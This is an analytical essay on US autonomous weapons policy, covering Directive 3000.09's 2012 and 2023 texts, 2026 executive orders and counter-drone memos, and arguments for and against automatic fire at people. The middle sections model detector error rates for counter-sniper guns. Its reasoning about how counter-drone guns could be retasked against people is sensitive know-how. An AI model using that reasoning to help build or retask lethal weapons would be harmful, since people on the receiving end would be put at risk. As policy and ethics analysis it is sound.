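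The directive's words about humans limit an exemption from senior approval, though they are easy to misread as a ban. An autonomous weapon that did not meet the exemption's conditions, including one that selected people, needed approval from two under secretaries of defence and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before formal development and again before fielding. With that approval, the Pentagon could build and use it. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, also explains that the directive neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop, a phrase that does not appear in it.

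Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles also had to be designed so that, if they lost contact with their operator, they could not pick targets that no authorised person had selected.

### What changed in 2023

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the phrase about humans with a requirement that the weapon select and engage "materiel targets". An operator must still supervise the weapon and be able to end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. The new text also covers networked defence, so the gun no longer has to be on the base or ship it protects.

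A larger change is a new exemption for weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The targets must again be materiel and an operator must supervise, but its wording does not require the attack to be time-critical or large. The new exemption therefore protects equipment even when the operator has plenty of time, whereas the 2012 exemption protected people from attacks that might be too fast for them to stop by hand.

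The directive relies on a Pentagon dictionary to define "materiel". In ordinary military usage, the word includes ships, aircraft and vehicles, with or without people inside. A gun on a drone boat could therefore apparently qualify for the exemption even if it fired automatically at an approaching crewed boat. The law of war and the rules of engagement would still apply, but the gun would be killing people to protect an uncrewed boat, which is quite different from shooting down a missile that is about to hit a crowded ship.

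The 2023 text no longer includes the sentence about lost contact. This may make little practical difference, because a weapon intended to choose new targets after losing contact would count as autonomous and need senior review, unless another exemption covered it.

The table compares the three rules for a weapon that an operator supervises. The rows about defending crewed ships and bases cover only attacks that are fast or large enough to qualify.

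| Automatic fire at | Canning's rule | 2012 directive | 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missile, shell or drone attacking a crewed ship or base | Allowed | Exempt from senior approval | Exempt from senior approval |
| A drone attacking an uncrewed boat | Allowed | Needs senior approval | Exempt from senior approval |
| A crewed boat attacking a warship | Allowed, since the boat is the target | Apparently exempt | Apparently exempt |
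| An enemy radar or tank during an offensive | Allowed | Needs senior approval | Needs senior approval |
| A person | An operator must control the weapon | Needs senior approval | Needs senior approval |

Canning's rule restricts attacks on people more than the directive does, but it restricts attacks on weapons less. The Israeli Harpy, for example, is a drone that searches for enemy radars and destroys them. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) dates it to the early 1990s and describes it as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Canning's rule would let a robot do the same job without anyone's permission, but the directive would require senior review of an American weapon of this kind because it attacks rather than defends.

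Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, the Pentagon's own announcement, said that the core of the directive was unchanged by the 2023 revision. Experts told Breaking Defense that the new text, which grew from 15 pages to 24, mainly clarified the process and imposed no major new limits. Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, thought the revision seemed designed to make it easier to add autonomous weapons to the arsenal. These readings are compatible, since a clearer process is easier to get through. On automatic defence, Klare's reading fits the text better than the Pentagon's, because the revision widened the exemption.

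### What senior review and the waiver require

Under the 2023 text, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs first review any weapon outside the exemptions. Before the military fields the weapon, there is a second review, in which the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research. The reviewers check, among other things, that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", that the weapon operates only within a set time and area, that the testing is realistic and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. The 2023 text added a check on risks to people and things that are not targets.

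If there is an urgent military need, any of the officials involved can ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the review. The 2012 waiver clause did not allow the legal review to be waived. The 2023 clause has no such exception, but a separate paragraph, which the waiver doesn't cover, still requires a legal review whenever the department buys or modifies one of these weapons.

Exempt weapons must still go through testing and legal review like other weapons. The department's acquisition rules must also require officials to document why a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding. Commanders may not use or modify a weapon in a way that falls outside the exemptions without specific approval. For example, a ship's captain who wanted to set an exempt gun to select people on a beach would first need approval from officials in Washington.

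The directive sets out how officials can authorise fully autonomous offensive weapons, but it doesn't establish whether they have done so. Just Security suggests that a natural reading of the directive is that the US military does not currently authorise such weapons. That goes a little beyond the text, though Just Security knows of no report that officials have authorised any.

Both versions of the directive exclude mines. Mines that kill whoever steps on them are probably the oldest weapons that fire at people without a command, but they do not need this senior review. Other rules and treaties may apply to them.

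### The update that President Trump ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and then to review it every year. It also orders a classified annex on sensitive national security issues by the same deadline. Just Security described the update as pending in late July, and no public report of a new text had appeared by early December. The 2023 version is therefore the latest public text, but it may no longer be in force, because the Pentagon may have finished the update without publishing it.

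The memorandum does not mention the exemption for automatic defence, materiel targets or fire at people. It tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which could lead to wider exemptions or a lighter review. But it also asks for reliable, controllable AI and rigorous testing, which could leave the safeguards much as they are. Nguyen and Horowitz write in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum places accountability for the use of AI within the military chain of command, not with outside regulators. Michael Horowitz led the Pentagon office that prepared the 2023 text.

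Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the order. Gallego (2026) warned that a hurried update could weaken the safeguards and cause deaths among American troops, allies and local civilians. He also warned that American forces depend on other countries for bases and permission to fly over them, and could lose both after a bad accident. An enemy might therefore try to trick an autonomous weapon into causing one, he wrote. This risk applies equally to exempt guns, since many of them are on bases in other countries. Gallego asked for answers by 26 June.

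Some proposals for the update would affect automatic defence indirectly. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, also from 2026, argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include the software that combines sensor data, chooses targets and assigns weapons to them. A base's air defence network could then count as an autonomous weapon even if each gun in it fired only on the network's signal. The exemption would have to apply to the whole network, including any weapons on it that could attack people.

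The 2012 text required the Pentagon to reissue, cancel or recertify the directive within five years. The new yearly review is much more frequent, but it is not the first fixed revision cycle in the directive's history, although CSIS also describes it that way.

### The counter-drone memos of autumn 2026

In a memo of 28 September, Hegseth told officials to speed up approval of weapons against drones and to treat delays in handling counter-drone requests as operational risks (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). The memo covers military bases, critical infrastructure and other sites inside the United States. It also calls for a single process to approve tested systems for use on military networks in days or weeks, rather than the months this had taken. A Pentagon task force, JIATF-401, collects hazard assessments and approved safety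 measures so that safety reviewers can draw on earlier work.

A corrected version of the guidance followed on 5 November. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that officials must record any delay or denial of a counter-drone request as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. The corrections send completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser, and remove a line about coordinating the pre-fielding review with a particular deputy general counsel. Both versions contain Hegseth's statement that "self-imposed restrictions" will not delay protection against drones.

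Vincent's articles do not mention Directive 3000.09 or suggest that Hegseth changed its exemption. He may not have needed to, because the directive already exempts from senior review a supervised gun that selects only drones and defends a base against fast or large attacks. The delays he describes therefore come from other steps, such as safety checks and getting permission to use radio frequencies.

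The memo could still affect the exemption in practice. Someone has to determine that a new counter-drone gun is for use against materiel, and ask what else it could select as a target. An official who delays approval to ask that question may now have to report a risk of inaction, while one who approves the gun has no matching duty to report a risk of action. This difference may give officials a reason to skip the question, though it doesn't show that anyone has.

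### Boats, aircraft and submarines with crews

A rule that machines may attack only objects can leave many people unprotected, as Canning's own precedents show. The anti-ship Tomahawk searched for ships, and CAPTOR released a homing torpedo when it detected the sound of a submarine. Both kinds of target normally have crews, and a large submarine can carry more than a hundred people. His description of the Phalanx lists aircraft as well as missiles among its targets. Canning accepted that people might die as "a secondary consequence" of attacking a weapon. The phrase is accurate in that the torpedo homes in on the submarine, but this does not make the crew's deaths any less predictable.

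The view has a narrow version, which allows automatic fire only at things with nobody aboard, and a broad version, which allows it at any military object. Canning's rule and the directive's exemption both accept the broad range of targets, though the directive allows such fire only in defence.

The arguments for drawing a line at people support the narrow version much better. A warship or tank is easier to recognise than a combatant, and its military character is fairly stable. But the main reason for letting machines fire at shells was that a mistake would do little harm, and that no longer holds when the target has a crew. A crew can also surrender, and a machine that detects only the hull would miss this, just as one that detects only a rifle would miss the surrender of the person carrying it.

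Still requiring a person's order to fire on crewed boats would probably weaken a ship's defences only slightly. A boat at 40 knots takes more than a minute to cross the Phalanx's range of about 1.5 kilometres, and operators already seem to look at boats through the gun's camera before it fires. Attacking jets are a harder case because a jet flying at 250 metres per second covers the same distance in 6 seconds. A navy could accept the narrow version for boats and still want an exception for aircraft, at least in wartime when no friendly or civilian aircraft are nearby.

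Drones make the two kinds of air target harder to tell apart. A light civilian aircraft flies at roughly the 50 metres per second assumed earlier for an attack drone, so a gun that sorts targets by speed could confuse them. The problem is more serious at a base inside the United States, where private pilots may stray into the wrong airspace, than on a warship in the Red Sea. A rule that permits fire only at uncrewed aircraft depends on the gun being able to identify them.

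### Guns that can hit a drone or a person

A rule that lets machines fire only at uncrewed targets still has to apply to guns that can physically shoot anything in front of them. The clearest example is the Russian AK-630M-2, which is advertised for use against people on shore, although operators appear to choose those targets.

The Phalanx's minimum target speed separates incoming weapons from people quite well, since a sprinter reaches about 10 metres per second and a typical cruise missile flies at about 300. A gun set to detect missiles is very unlikely to select a person on foot.

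No such gap exists for small drones. A quadcopter can hover, so a gun for shooting one down can't ignore slow or stationary objects. It usually relies instead on a camera and software that recognises the shape and movement of a drone. Small drones are also light and fly low, so a turret with an ordinary machine gun can bring them down. The Army's new Gunslinger fire control system is for shooting at small drones. An anti-drone turret with a machine gun has much the same parts as a sentry gun: a camera, a computer, a motorised mount and a weapon that can kill a person. Much of the difference between them can be in what the software recognises as a target.

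Some defences against drones, such as jammers that cut a drone's radio link, avoid the problem because they can't shoot anybody, whatever target their software selects. The 2023 directive exempts autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, and doesn't require an operator to supervise them. But jamming is less effective against a drone that navigates by itself, which is one reason to want a gun as well.

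Some interceptors, meaning missiles or drones that fly into an incoming drone, may be easier than others to adapt for use against people. An interceptor that homes on a fast object in the air is poorly suited to attacking a person on the ground, but one that steers by camera may need only different software, and perhaps a different warhead, to do so.

### Software limits and rules of engagement

Defenders of this distinction reply that the limits owners set on a gun's use matter more than what it could hit. Almost any weapon can kill the wrong person, and armies deal with this through training, orders and punishment. An automatic gun allows additional controls. Engineers can restrict the software to certain kinds of target, crews can mark sectors where the gun will not fire, and a password can lock the automatic mode. Rules of engagement then determine when anyone may switch that mode on.

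Directive 3000.09 supports this reply. A soldier could not lawfully turn a counter-drone gun into a sentry gun by changing a setting, because a commander needs specific approval before using an exempt weapon outside the exemption. Giving an exempt drone gun new software to select people would require a separate senior review. A weapon that officials have already reviewed also needs a new review if its intended targets change substantially.

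Armed forces also appear to use less autonomy than their weapons offer. Just Security cites the Altius, a drone that the American company Anduril markets with an operator on the loop. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack. The maker of the Super aEgis II reported the same restraint among its customers. The two statements agree, but both come from companies that want to appear responsible.

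The weakness of the reply is that the people who set these limits can also remove them. Just Security observes that some weapons could already act by themselves and that only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous. Doctrine can change in a week if a war is going badly. The maker of the Super aEgis II can reportedly remove most of the weapon's safeguards for customers who ask. Canning's "Dial-a-Level" control would have put the setting on the robot itself.

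Software is especially easy to change, and the Pentagon's 2023 directive requires tests to confirm that the algorithms in AI weapons "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". Engineers need to be able to correct a gun that has started firing at the wrong things. But if they can quickly retrain a gun to ignore birds, they can probably also retrain it to recognise people. A network adds another place where someone could change the limit, because a gun that takes its targets from central software will fire at whatever that software sends, unless the gun has its own check.

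The defenders' reply is convincing for a weapon like the Phalanx in its anti-missile role, where physics and software both prevent it from targeting people. For a camera-guided machine gun, the reply depends on trusting the government that owns the gun, and outsiders can check little. The Pentagon could help by publishing its records of why it exempts a weapon, but the directive does not require it to.

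Designers could build a firmer limit into the hardware. A mechanical stop that kept the barrel pointing above the horizon would prevent a gun from shooting people on level ground in front of it, and nobody could remove it with a software update. But the stop would also prevent the gun from hitting drones flying just above the ground, and an attacker who knew about it would send drones in low.

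## The view that machines may be authorised to fire at people

Some officials and scholars see no reason to permanently ban weapons from shooting people without a human command for each shot. They think a government may authorise such a weapon if tests and legal reviews show that it can comply with the law of war where it will operate. The best-known defenders of this view are Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office prepared the 2023 directive, the American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, and Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology.

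None of these writers proposes sending an automatic gun into a crowded town now. Anderson and Waxman wrote in *Armed Robots*, published in The New Republic, that the United States had never been interested in "trigger-pulling robot soldiers chasing down their human enemies". But Arkin has named countersniper work among the few missions that might suit such a weapon, so automatic return fire at a gunman is a good test of the view.

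### Human judgement before the shot

The directive requires human judgement but not a person in the loop. Horowitz (2025) argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that people can exercise that judgement before the weapon selects a target, when a commander authorises the use of force and an operator launches the weapon or switches on its automatic mode. He writes that an operator normally controls the Phalanx, one of his examples, and can switch it to automatic when more threats arrive than a person can track and engage.

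Horowitz extends the reasoning to weapons that nobody can call back. An air-to-air missile might use image-recognition software to find its own target in an area where the enemy has cut off communications. A person would still have decided to use force there and would answer for the result, as with the radar-guided missiles that air forces already fire. He suggests dropping terms such as "human in the loop", because they imply constant supervision that even ordinary weapons don't have.

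A hidden sniper fits this framework well. In its *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020), a submission to the UN talks, the United States lists as one use of autonomy attacking specific targets that the operator did not know about when activating the weapon. A commander could in principle decide that anyone who shoots at a patrol in a certain valley on a certain night is a lawful target, and rely on the gun to detect the shooter.

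Kate Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, has proposed a formal version of such a decision, called an advance control directive. Devitt modelled it on the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. Commanders would study a fast weapon in slowed-down simulations, work through its choices one at a time, and record what it is permitted to do. Devitt does not specify the legal and ethical limits that each directive would need.

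Horowitz's examples are missiles, aircraft and tanks, so they are less helpful for judging weapons that fire at gunmen. He concedes that software that accurately targets ships or planes is easier to imagine than software that attacks individual people, and that judging whether a particular person is a combatant is harder still. His rule of thumb is that autonomous weapons become easier to justify the "cleaner" the battlefield is. He makes a good case that a commander could remain accountable for automatic fire at people, but gives little reason to think that any particular gun could fire at people well.

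Senior review is supposed to settle that for each weapon, but there is little public record of it. *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (Kahn, 2023) cites a 2019 report by researchers for the US Congress, who knew of no weapon that had gone through the review. Kahn saw no evidence that this had changed by March 2023. The Pentagon may have held reviews in secret, but outsiders can't yet judge how strict they would be.

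### Existing law and weapons review

Anderson and Waxman's 2013 essay *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* argues that the law of war already covers these weapons. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons anyway. Their *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law* (2017) gives three grounds on which a weapon is unlawful in itself: it is indiscriminate by nature, it causes unnecessary suffering to combatants, or its users cannot control its harmful effects, as with a virus.

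Few weapons fail these tests, and Anderson and Waxman deny that a weapon fails merely because a machine selects the target. Schmitt and Thurnher's *Out of the loop* (2013) takes the same position. Reviews do sometimes stop a weapon, as when Pentagon lawyers rejected blinding lasers in the 1990s. Even if a weapon passes, each use of it must still be lawful, so using the same gun could be lawful in an empty desert but unlawful in a city street.

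One of Anderson and Waxman's harder cases closely resembles the counter-sniper robots. Peacekeepers in a city face snipers, and small armed robots scout ahead of them. At first a robot only looks for signs of enemy weapons and alerts an operator, who decides whether to shoot. In a later version the operator can only veto an attack. Later still, the robot fires by itself and needs an operator's permission only if it estimates civilian harm above a set level. Anderson and Waxman think automation could protect the soldiers and might also help them tell attackers from civilians. *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Anderson, Reisner and Waxman, 2014) adds that soldiers less exposed to enemy fire feel less pressure to answer a threat with greater force, which could also spare civilians.

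Critics object that a machine's decision to kill violates human dignity. Anderson and Waxman reply that dignity has to give way at some point if the machine clearly kills fewer people and does less damage. They would seek accountability mainly by holding the state or armed group responsible for how it plans its operations, and less by putting individuals on trial.

They also oppose a treaty ban. They argue that the governments most likely to build such weapons would not accept one, and that a ban on research would forfeit any benefit to civilians before anyone knew how large it was. In 2013 they predicted that states would never agree on what to prohibit, because automation advances in small steps. That prediction looks weaker now that the UN expert group has agreed on the basic elements of a working description, in September 2026, though agreeing on how to describe a weapon is much easier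 than agreeing to ban it.

In their 2013 essay, Anderson and Waxman warn that they expect someone to build a weapon that targets only whoever "is firing a weapon and is probably hostile", and that may be unable to take account of civilians nearby. They say that the United States and its allies would not consider such a weapon legal, and that it would be much easier to build than a lawful one. A robot like REDOWL with a machine gun and no operator would match this description closely. Yet they also suggest that designers could begin a list of lawful targets with people or weapons "firing at the robot". The two passages are compatible only if the robot checks much more than where the shot came from.

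Other writers doubt that existing law is enough. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2025) repeats the organisation's call for new binding rules. *Handle With Care* (2023) argues that even perfect compliance with the law of war would allow morally wrongful killing on a massive scale. Anderson and Waxman could answer that this is equally true of human soldiers. Still, this argument means that passing a legal review is not enough to show that an automatic gun is acceptable.

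### Fear, anger and soldiers under fire

Arkin's argument in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* starts from how badly people behave in war. He expects robots to behave better than soldiers, though not perfectly. A robot has no fear or anger, and because it does not have to protect itself, it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target. It could also have better sensors, combine information faster, and avoid people's habit of fitting new information to what they already believe.

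He draws on a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines who had served in Iraq. About 10 percent reported mistreating civilians by hitting or kicking them or by damaging their property unnecessarily. Seventeen percent thought troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat civilians, and those who had lost a team member also committed more violations.

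The finding about lost comrades is relevant to sniper attacks, because soldiers who have just seen a friend shot may decide where to fire back. But the survey covered attitudes and mistreatment, and did not measure how often soldiers under fire shoot the wrong person, which is the error rate a robot would have to improve on.

Arkin and his colleagues also designed software called an ethical governor, which he describes in a collection published by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2017). It blocks any attack that would break its programmed prohibitions, which are drawn from the law of war and the rules of engagement. It also requires an order from a human commander that covers the attack. Arkin thought in 2017 that this kind of technology might be usable in battle in a decade or two. Image recognition has improved greatly since then, but the governor can apply a rule about civilians only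 if the robot's sensors have detected them. Arkin's *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* lists recognising people who are out of the fight, such as the wounded, among the profound technical challenges that remained in 2013.

Arkin (2015) would restrict robots authorised to fire at people to narrow missions whose moral rules designers can work out beforehand, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding the edge of the Korean DMZ. The robots would work alongside soldiers, with a human able to override them, and only in intense wars between states. He excludes counterinsurgency because of the risk to civilians, and supports a moratorium until researchers know whether the humanitarian benefits are real. These conditions rule out the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, for which engineers developed much of the counter-sniper equipment.

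Two of the arguments for this view are also in tension. A robot that does not need to protect itself can delay firing, and the United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018) lists a reduced need for immediate fire in self-defence among the benefits for civilians. But such a robot can usually wait for a person to decide. A lost radio link could prevent that, though this is less of a problem for a robot working beside its own troops. The case for automatic return fire therefore depends mostly on protecting those troops, and on how much sooner the gun would shoot than if a person decided.

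### What return fire can still prevent

C-RAM shoots at the shell, but a gun that returns fire shoots at the person who fired. By the time a shot can be detected, the bullet has left the barrel, and hitting the shooter cannot stop it. Return fire can only prevent later shots or stop the shooter from escaping.

Suppose a sniper fires from 600 metres away and the bullet, averaging 600 metres per second, arrives after one second. The sound of the muzzle blast takes about 1.8 seconds, so a detector that needs both the crack and the thump cannot calculate the range until after the bullet has struck. Assume that the computer then takes 0.1 seconds, the gun mount needs one second to turn, and the gun's own bullets need one second to reach the sniper. The first automatic round arrives 3.9 seconds after the sniper fired. An infrared sensor that detected the flash could reduce this to 2.1 seconds.

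With the sound detector, the first round arrives after 8.9 seconds if an operator takes five seconds to look through the camera and approve the shot. The table shows the harm that might result from that five-second delay. All the timings are assumptions.

| Attacker | Shots fired before an automatic reply arrives | Shots fired before an approved reply arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Sniper who fires once and ducks | 1 | 1 |
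| Rifleman who fires every 3 seconds | 2 | 3 |
| Machine-gunner firing 10 rounds a second | About 40 | About 90 |

When a sniper fires once, the faster reply only improves the chance of hitting him before he leaves, which may save someone on another day. A machine-gunner could easily kill people in the extra five seconds. But an operator might also need less than five seconds to respond to him, because a gun that keeps firing is easier to find and recognise.

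CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, asks whether autonomous weapons should be treated differently when they defend people. The comparison with C-RAM suggests that "defence" covers two rather different acts. One is destroying a weapon that is already on its way to someone. The other is killing a person because of what he will probably do next, which relies on a prediction that intercepting a shell does not require, even if that prediction is usually right.

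### The duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution

The source of a gunshot, unlike an incoming shell, may not be a lawful target, or may stop being one after the shot.

The duty of distinction requires attackers to use reasonable judgement in the circumstances to tell combatants from civilians. An enemy soldier who fires is a lawful target until he surrenders, and a civilian who joins the fighting loses protection while taking part. A shopkeeper who fires at a looter has not joined the fighting, but his shot would sound much the same to the detector as a sniper's. In the example above, the automatic gun fires 2.9 seconds after the sniper does. Few snipers would surrender in that time, but one might surrender before the gun stopped firing, or before it fired at all if it was late, and the microphones would not detect that he had raised his hands.

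Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Anderson and Waxman call this a comparison of apples and oranges, with no accepted formula. When troops return fire at a sniper, the advantage is stopping one gunman, and the harm depends on who else is in the room or behind the wall. Shots from an empty barn and a block of flats may both be easy to locate, but the location does not show how many people are inside. The harm also depends on the weapon, since a heavy machine gun can fire through walls that would stop rounds from a lighter one.

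The third duty is to take feasible precautions to spare civilians, such as checking the target and calling off an attack that turns out to be a mistake. Anderson and Waxman stress that "feasible" leaves commanders reasonable discretion, and that the law judges their decisions on the information available at the time. Even so, having an operator look through a camera for five seconds seems to be a feasible precaution if it adds little risk to the troops. A commander under sustained machine-gun fire would have a better argument for skipping it.

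Roorda argued that the machine need not perform the duty of distinction itself, and the Department of Defense told the UN talks in 2017 that the same is true of proportionality. Anderson and Waxman have moved towards this position. In 2013 they wrote that a completely autonomous weapon would have to address both distinction and proportionality, though early models could avoid the hardest judgements by following stricter rules. By 2017 they emphasised that a weapon need not be able to follow all the law by itself if its users restrict it enough.

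This is probably the better reading of the law, since a homing missile can't assess civilian harm either. But it places a heavy burden on the commander who switches the gun on, who must have good grounds to believe, before anyone has fired, that every shooter in the area will be an enemy and that firing at any of them will not do excessive harm. That may be realistic on a front line that civilians have left, but not in a market street.

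### How often the gun would aim at the right source

A gunshot detector that classifies most sounds correctly can still be wrong about most of the sounds it flags. Suppose that a detector in a town picks up 1,000 noises resembling gunshots over several weeks, and only 20 are hostile shots. If it flags 94 percent of the hostile shots, the rate REDOWL reportedly achieved on a shooting range, and 5 percent of the other noises, it will flag about 19 hostile shots and 49 other noises. A gun that fired at the source of all 68 would aim at the right target about 28 percent of the time.

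In general, the share of correct responses is

*p* = *hs* / (*hs* + (1 − *h*)*f*),

where *h* is the share of events that are hostile, *s* the share of hostile shots that the detector flags, and *f* the share of other events that it flags by mistake. The low result in the town comes mainly from *h*. Harmless events outnumber hostile ones by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate produces more false alarms than real ones.

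The 5 percent assumption is also generous, because a gunshot detector is supposed to flag gunshots, whoever fires them. If 100 of the 980 harmless events were real shots by friendly soldiers, police or residents, the detector would flag about 94 of them and 44 of the other 880 noises. Only 12 percent of its responses would then be correct.

The result is very different in a battle. If 800 of the 1,000 events are hostile and the rest are noise, 99 percent of the responses are correct. But much of the other shooting comes from one's own side. If all 200 of the other events were friendly shots, the detector would flag 188 of them, and one response in five would be aimed at a friendly soldier.

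| Setting, per 1,000 events | Correct responses | Wrong responses | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town: 20 hostile shots, 980 other noises | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| Town: 20 hostile shots, 100 other real shots, 880 noises | 19 | 138 | 12% |
| Battle: 800 hostile shots, 200 other noises | 752 | 10 | 99% |
| Battle: 800 hostile shots, 200 friendly shots | 752 | 188 | 80% |

By the earlier inequality, at 28 percent, firing at once is better on average only if the harm it prevents, *H*, is more than 2.6 times the harm of a mistaken shot, *W*. Delay would have to lead to well over two deaths for each death caused by a mistaken shot, which is implausible if the sniper fires once and ducks. At 99 percent, *H* needs to be only about a seventy-fifth of *W*. With these detection rates, about a third of all events must be hostile for nine in ten responses to be correct.

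These percentages concern the source of the sound, not whether the gun would hit the shooter or a neighbour. They also do not show how well people would do with the same 68 alerts. An operator with a camera would presumably dismiss the fireworks and might recognise a policeman, but could also approve some bad shots under stress. Arkin's argument would be much stronger if a test showed that operators did no better than the machine.

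### Narrow zones, better sensors and non-lethal responses

Defenders of automatic return fire can answer that nobody has to use it in a town. Restricting the gun to an area with few civilians raises *h*, which affects the result more than any likely improvement in the microphones. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) lists geographic limits as one way to keep a weapon's actions within its users' intentions. A strip of land between two armies, after the villagers have left, might come close to the battle rows in the table.

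This is the best of the replies, but it depends on civilians staying out of the zone. Refugees crossed the Korean DMZ, which Samsung's engineers had assumed civilians would avoid. The good record of existing automatic weapons also gives the reply little support because, as Sari (2026) points out in *Target Selection by AWS*, armed forces have so far used them mainly against targets such as missiles and military aircraft, in places where civilians are mostly absent.

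Anderson and Waxman suggest adding hard rules, such as one that forbids a weapon to fire if it detects any human within a set distance of the target. Such a rule works well when the target is a tank in open country. When the target is a sniper in a building, the sensors may not be able to detect people in the next room. The rule won't protect those people if the gun is programmed to treat unseen rooms as empty, but if it is programmed to treat them as occupied, it will rarely fire in a built-up area.

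A second sensor can remove many false alarms. Suppose the gun also requires an infrared sensor to detect a muzzle flash, and that this sensor confirms 90 percent of real shots and 5 percent of the other flagged noises. In the first town example, the correct share rises from 28 to 87 percent, but the gun misses about two more hostile shots. In the second town example, where 100 of the harmless events are real shots, the share rises only from 12 to 16 percent, because a policeman's pistol also produces a flash and neither sensor can identify who is shooting.

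The path of the bullet is more informative. A bullet's crack carries information about its path, so a detector could ignore shots that did not pass near the troops it protects. That would exclude most shots by shopkeepers and by friendly soldiers firing away from the robot, but not shots by a friendly unit firing past the robot at an enemy on the other side, or by a resident who mistakes the patrol for looters. Radio beacons on friendly soldiers would help identify the friendly unit but not the resident.

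Warnings are less useful against snipers than against intruders. A sentry gun can call out to someone approaching a fence because that person has not yet attacked and may turn back. A spoken warning to a sniper gives him time to leave or fire again, and loses the seconds that automatic fire is meant to save. Notices posted around a zone beforehand avoid this delay, but some civilians will not see them or will have nowhere else to go.

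Automatic responses that injure nobody avoid most of these difficulties. A vehicle could release smoke, sound an alarm and turn its camera toward the shot without waiting for an operator. In the first town example, the 49 mistakes would waste 49 smoke canisters and annoy some residents. Because *W* is so small, a detector that is right 28 percent of the time could be good enough. Smoke may also protect troops from a second shot even if nobody knows who fired the first. However, it would let some snipers escape and might block the soldiers' own view. A machine-gunner could also keep firing into it, so automatic lethal fire still has the most to offer in the heavy ambush on an emptied battlefield.

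## The view that machines must never fire at people, and the treaty talks

Some opponents of automatic fire at people would forbid it even on a battlefield that civilians have left. The ICRC, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, want a treaty that bans weapons from selecting and attacking people. They would make no exception for a weapon that had passed tests or a senior review. They would let machines fire at incoming missiles within limits, and don't ask navies to give up the Phalanx.

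In November 2026 the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) considered whether to start negotiating a treaty, but settled for a much vaguer commitment.

### What the ICRC proposed in 2021

The ICRC published its position in May 2021. It says that after someone switches on an autonomous weapon, the weapon strikes whatever its sensors match to a "target profile", a general description such as the speed and path of a missile or the heat and shape of a tank. The user therefore doesn't know exactly what the weapon will strike, or when and where.

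The ICRC asked for two bans, and for limits on the autonomous weapons that remain:

- A ban on unpredictable weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.
- A ban on weapons that people design or use to apply force against persons.
- Limits on the types of target, for example to objects that are military by nature.
- Limits on the duration, area and scale of use, so that a person can still make a judgement about a specific attack.
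- Limits on the situation, for example to places without civilians.
- Human supervision, with the ability to step in and switch the weapon off in time.

A Phalanx on a warship in open water meets most of these requirements. It fires at missiles, its range is short, and there are usually few civilians nearby. Its crew can switch it off, although they have little chance of stepping in "in time" during the last five seconds of a missile's flight.

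C-RAM is a harder case because it often protects bases in cities. The ICRC gave use only where there are no civilians as just one example of a possible limit. If a treaty made that limit absolute, the guns at the US embassy in Baghdad could not fire in automatic mode. It would not affect crews who approve each engagement, as the instructors at Fort Sill taught.

In August 2026 the ICRC proposed treaty language for the ban on targeting people. The ban would cover weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and any other weapon whose target profile represents people. The quoted words are almost the same as the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997. That treaty forbids mines that a person sets off but allows mines designed to be set off by vehicles, so the ICRC is asking states to extend a distinction that most of them already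 accept.

Limiting targets to objects that are military by nature could restrict defensive guns more than it first appears to. Under this limit, a Phalanx could fire automatically at a warship but not at a fishing boat packed with explosives, which is a military target only because of its use. A shop-bought quadcopter carrying a grenade may also count as military only by its use. The ICRC wants the limit because an object's use can change before the weapon strikes. That is a weak reason for sparing an armed drone on its final approach, so a treaty would probably need a special rule for such drones.

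### C-RAM in Human Rights Watch's report of 2012

*Losing Humanity* (2012), which Human Rights Watch published with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, called for a ban on "fully autonomous weapons". It grouped C-RAM with the Phalanx, Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS, and treated them all as a step towards full autonomy.

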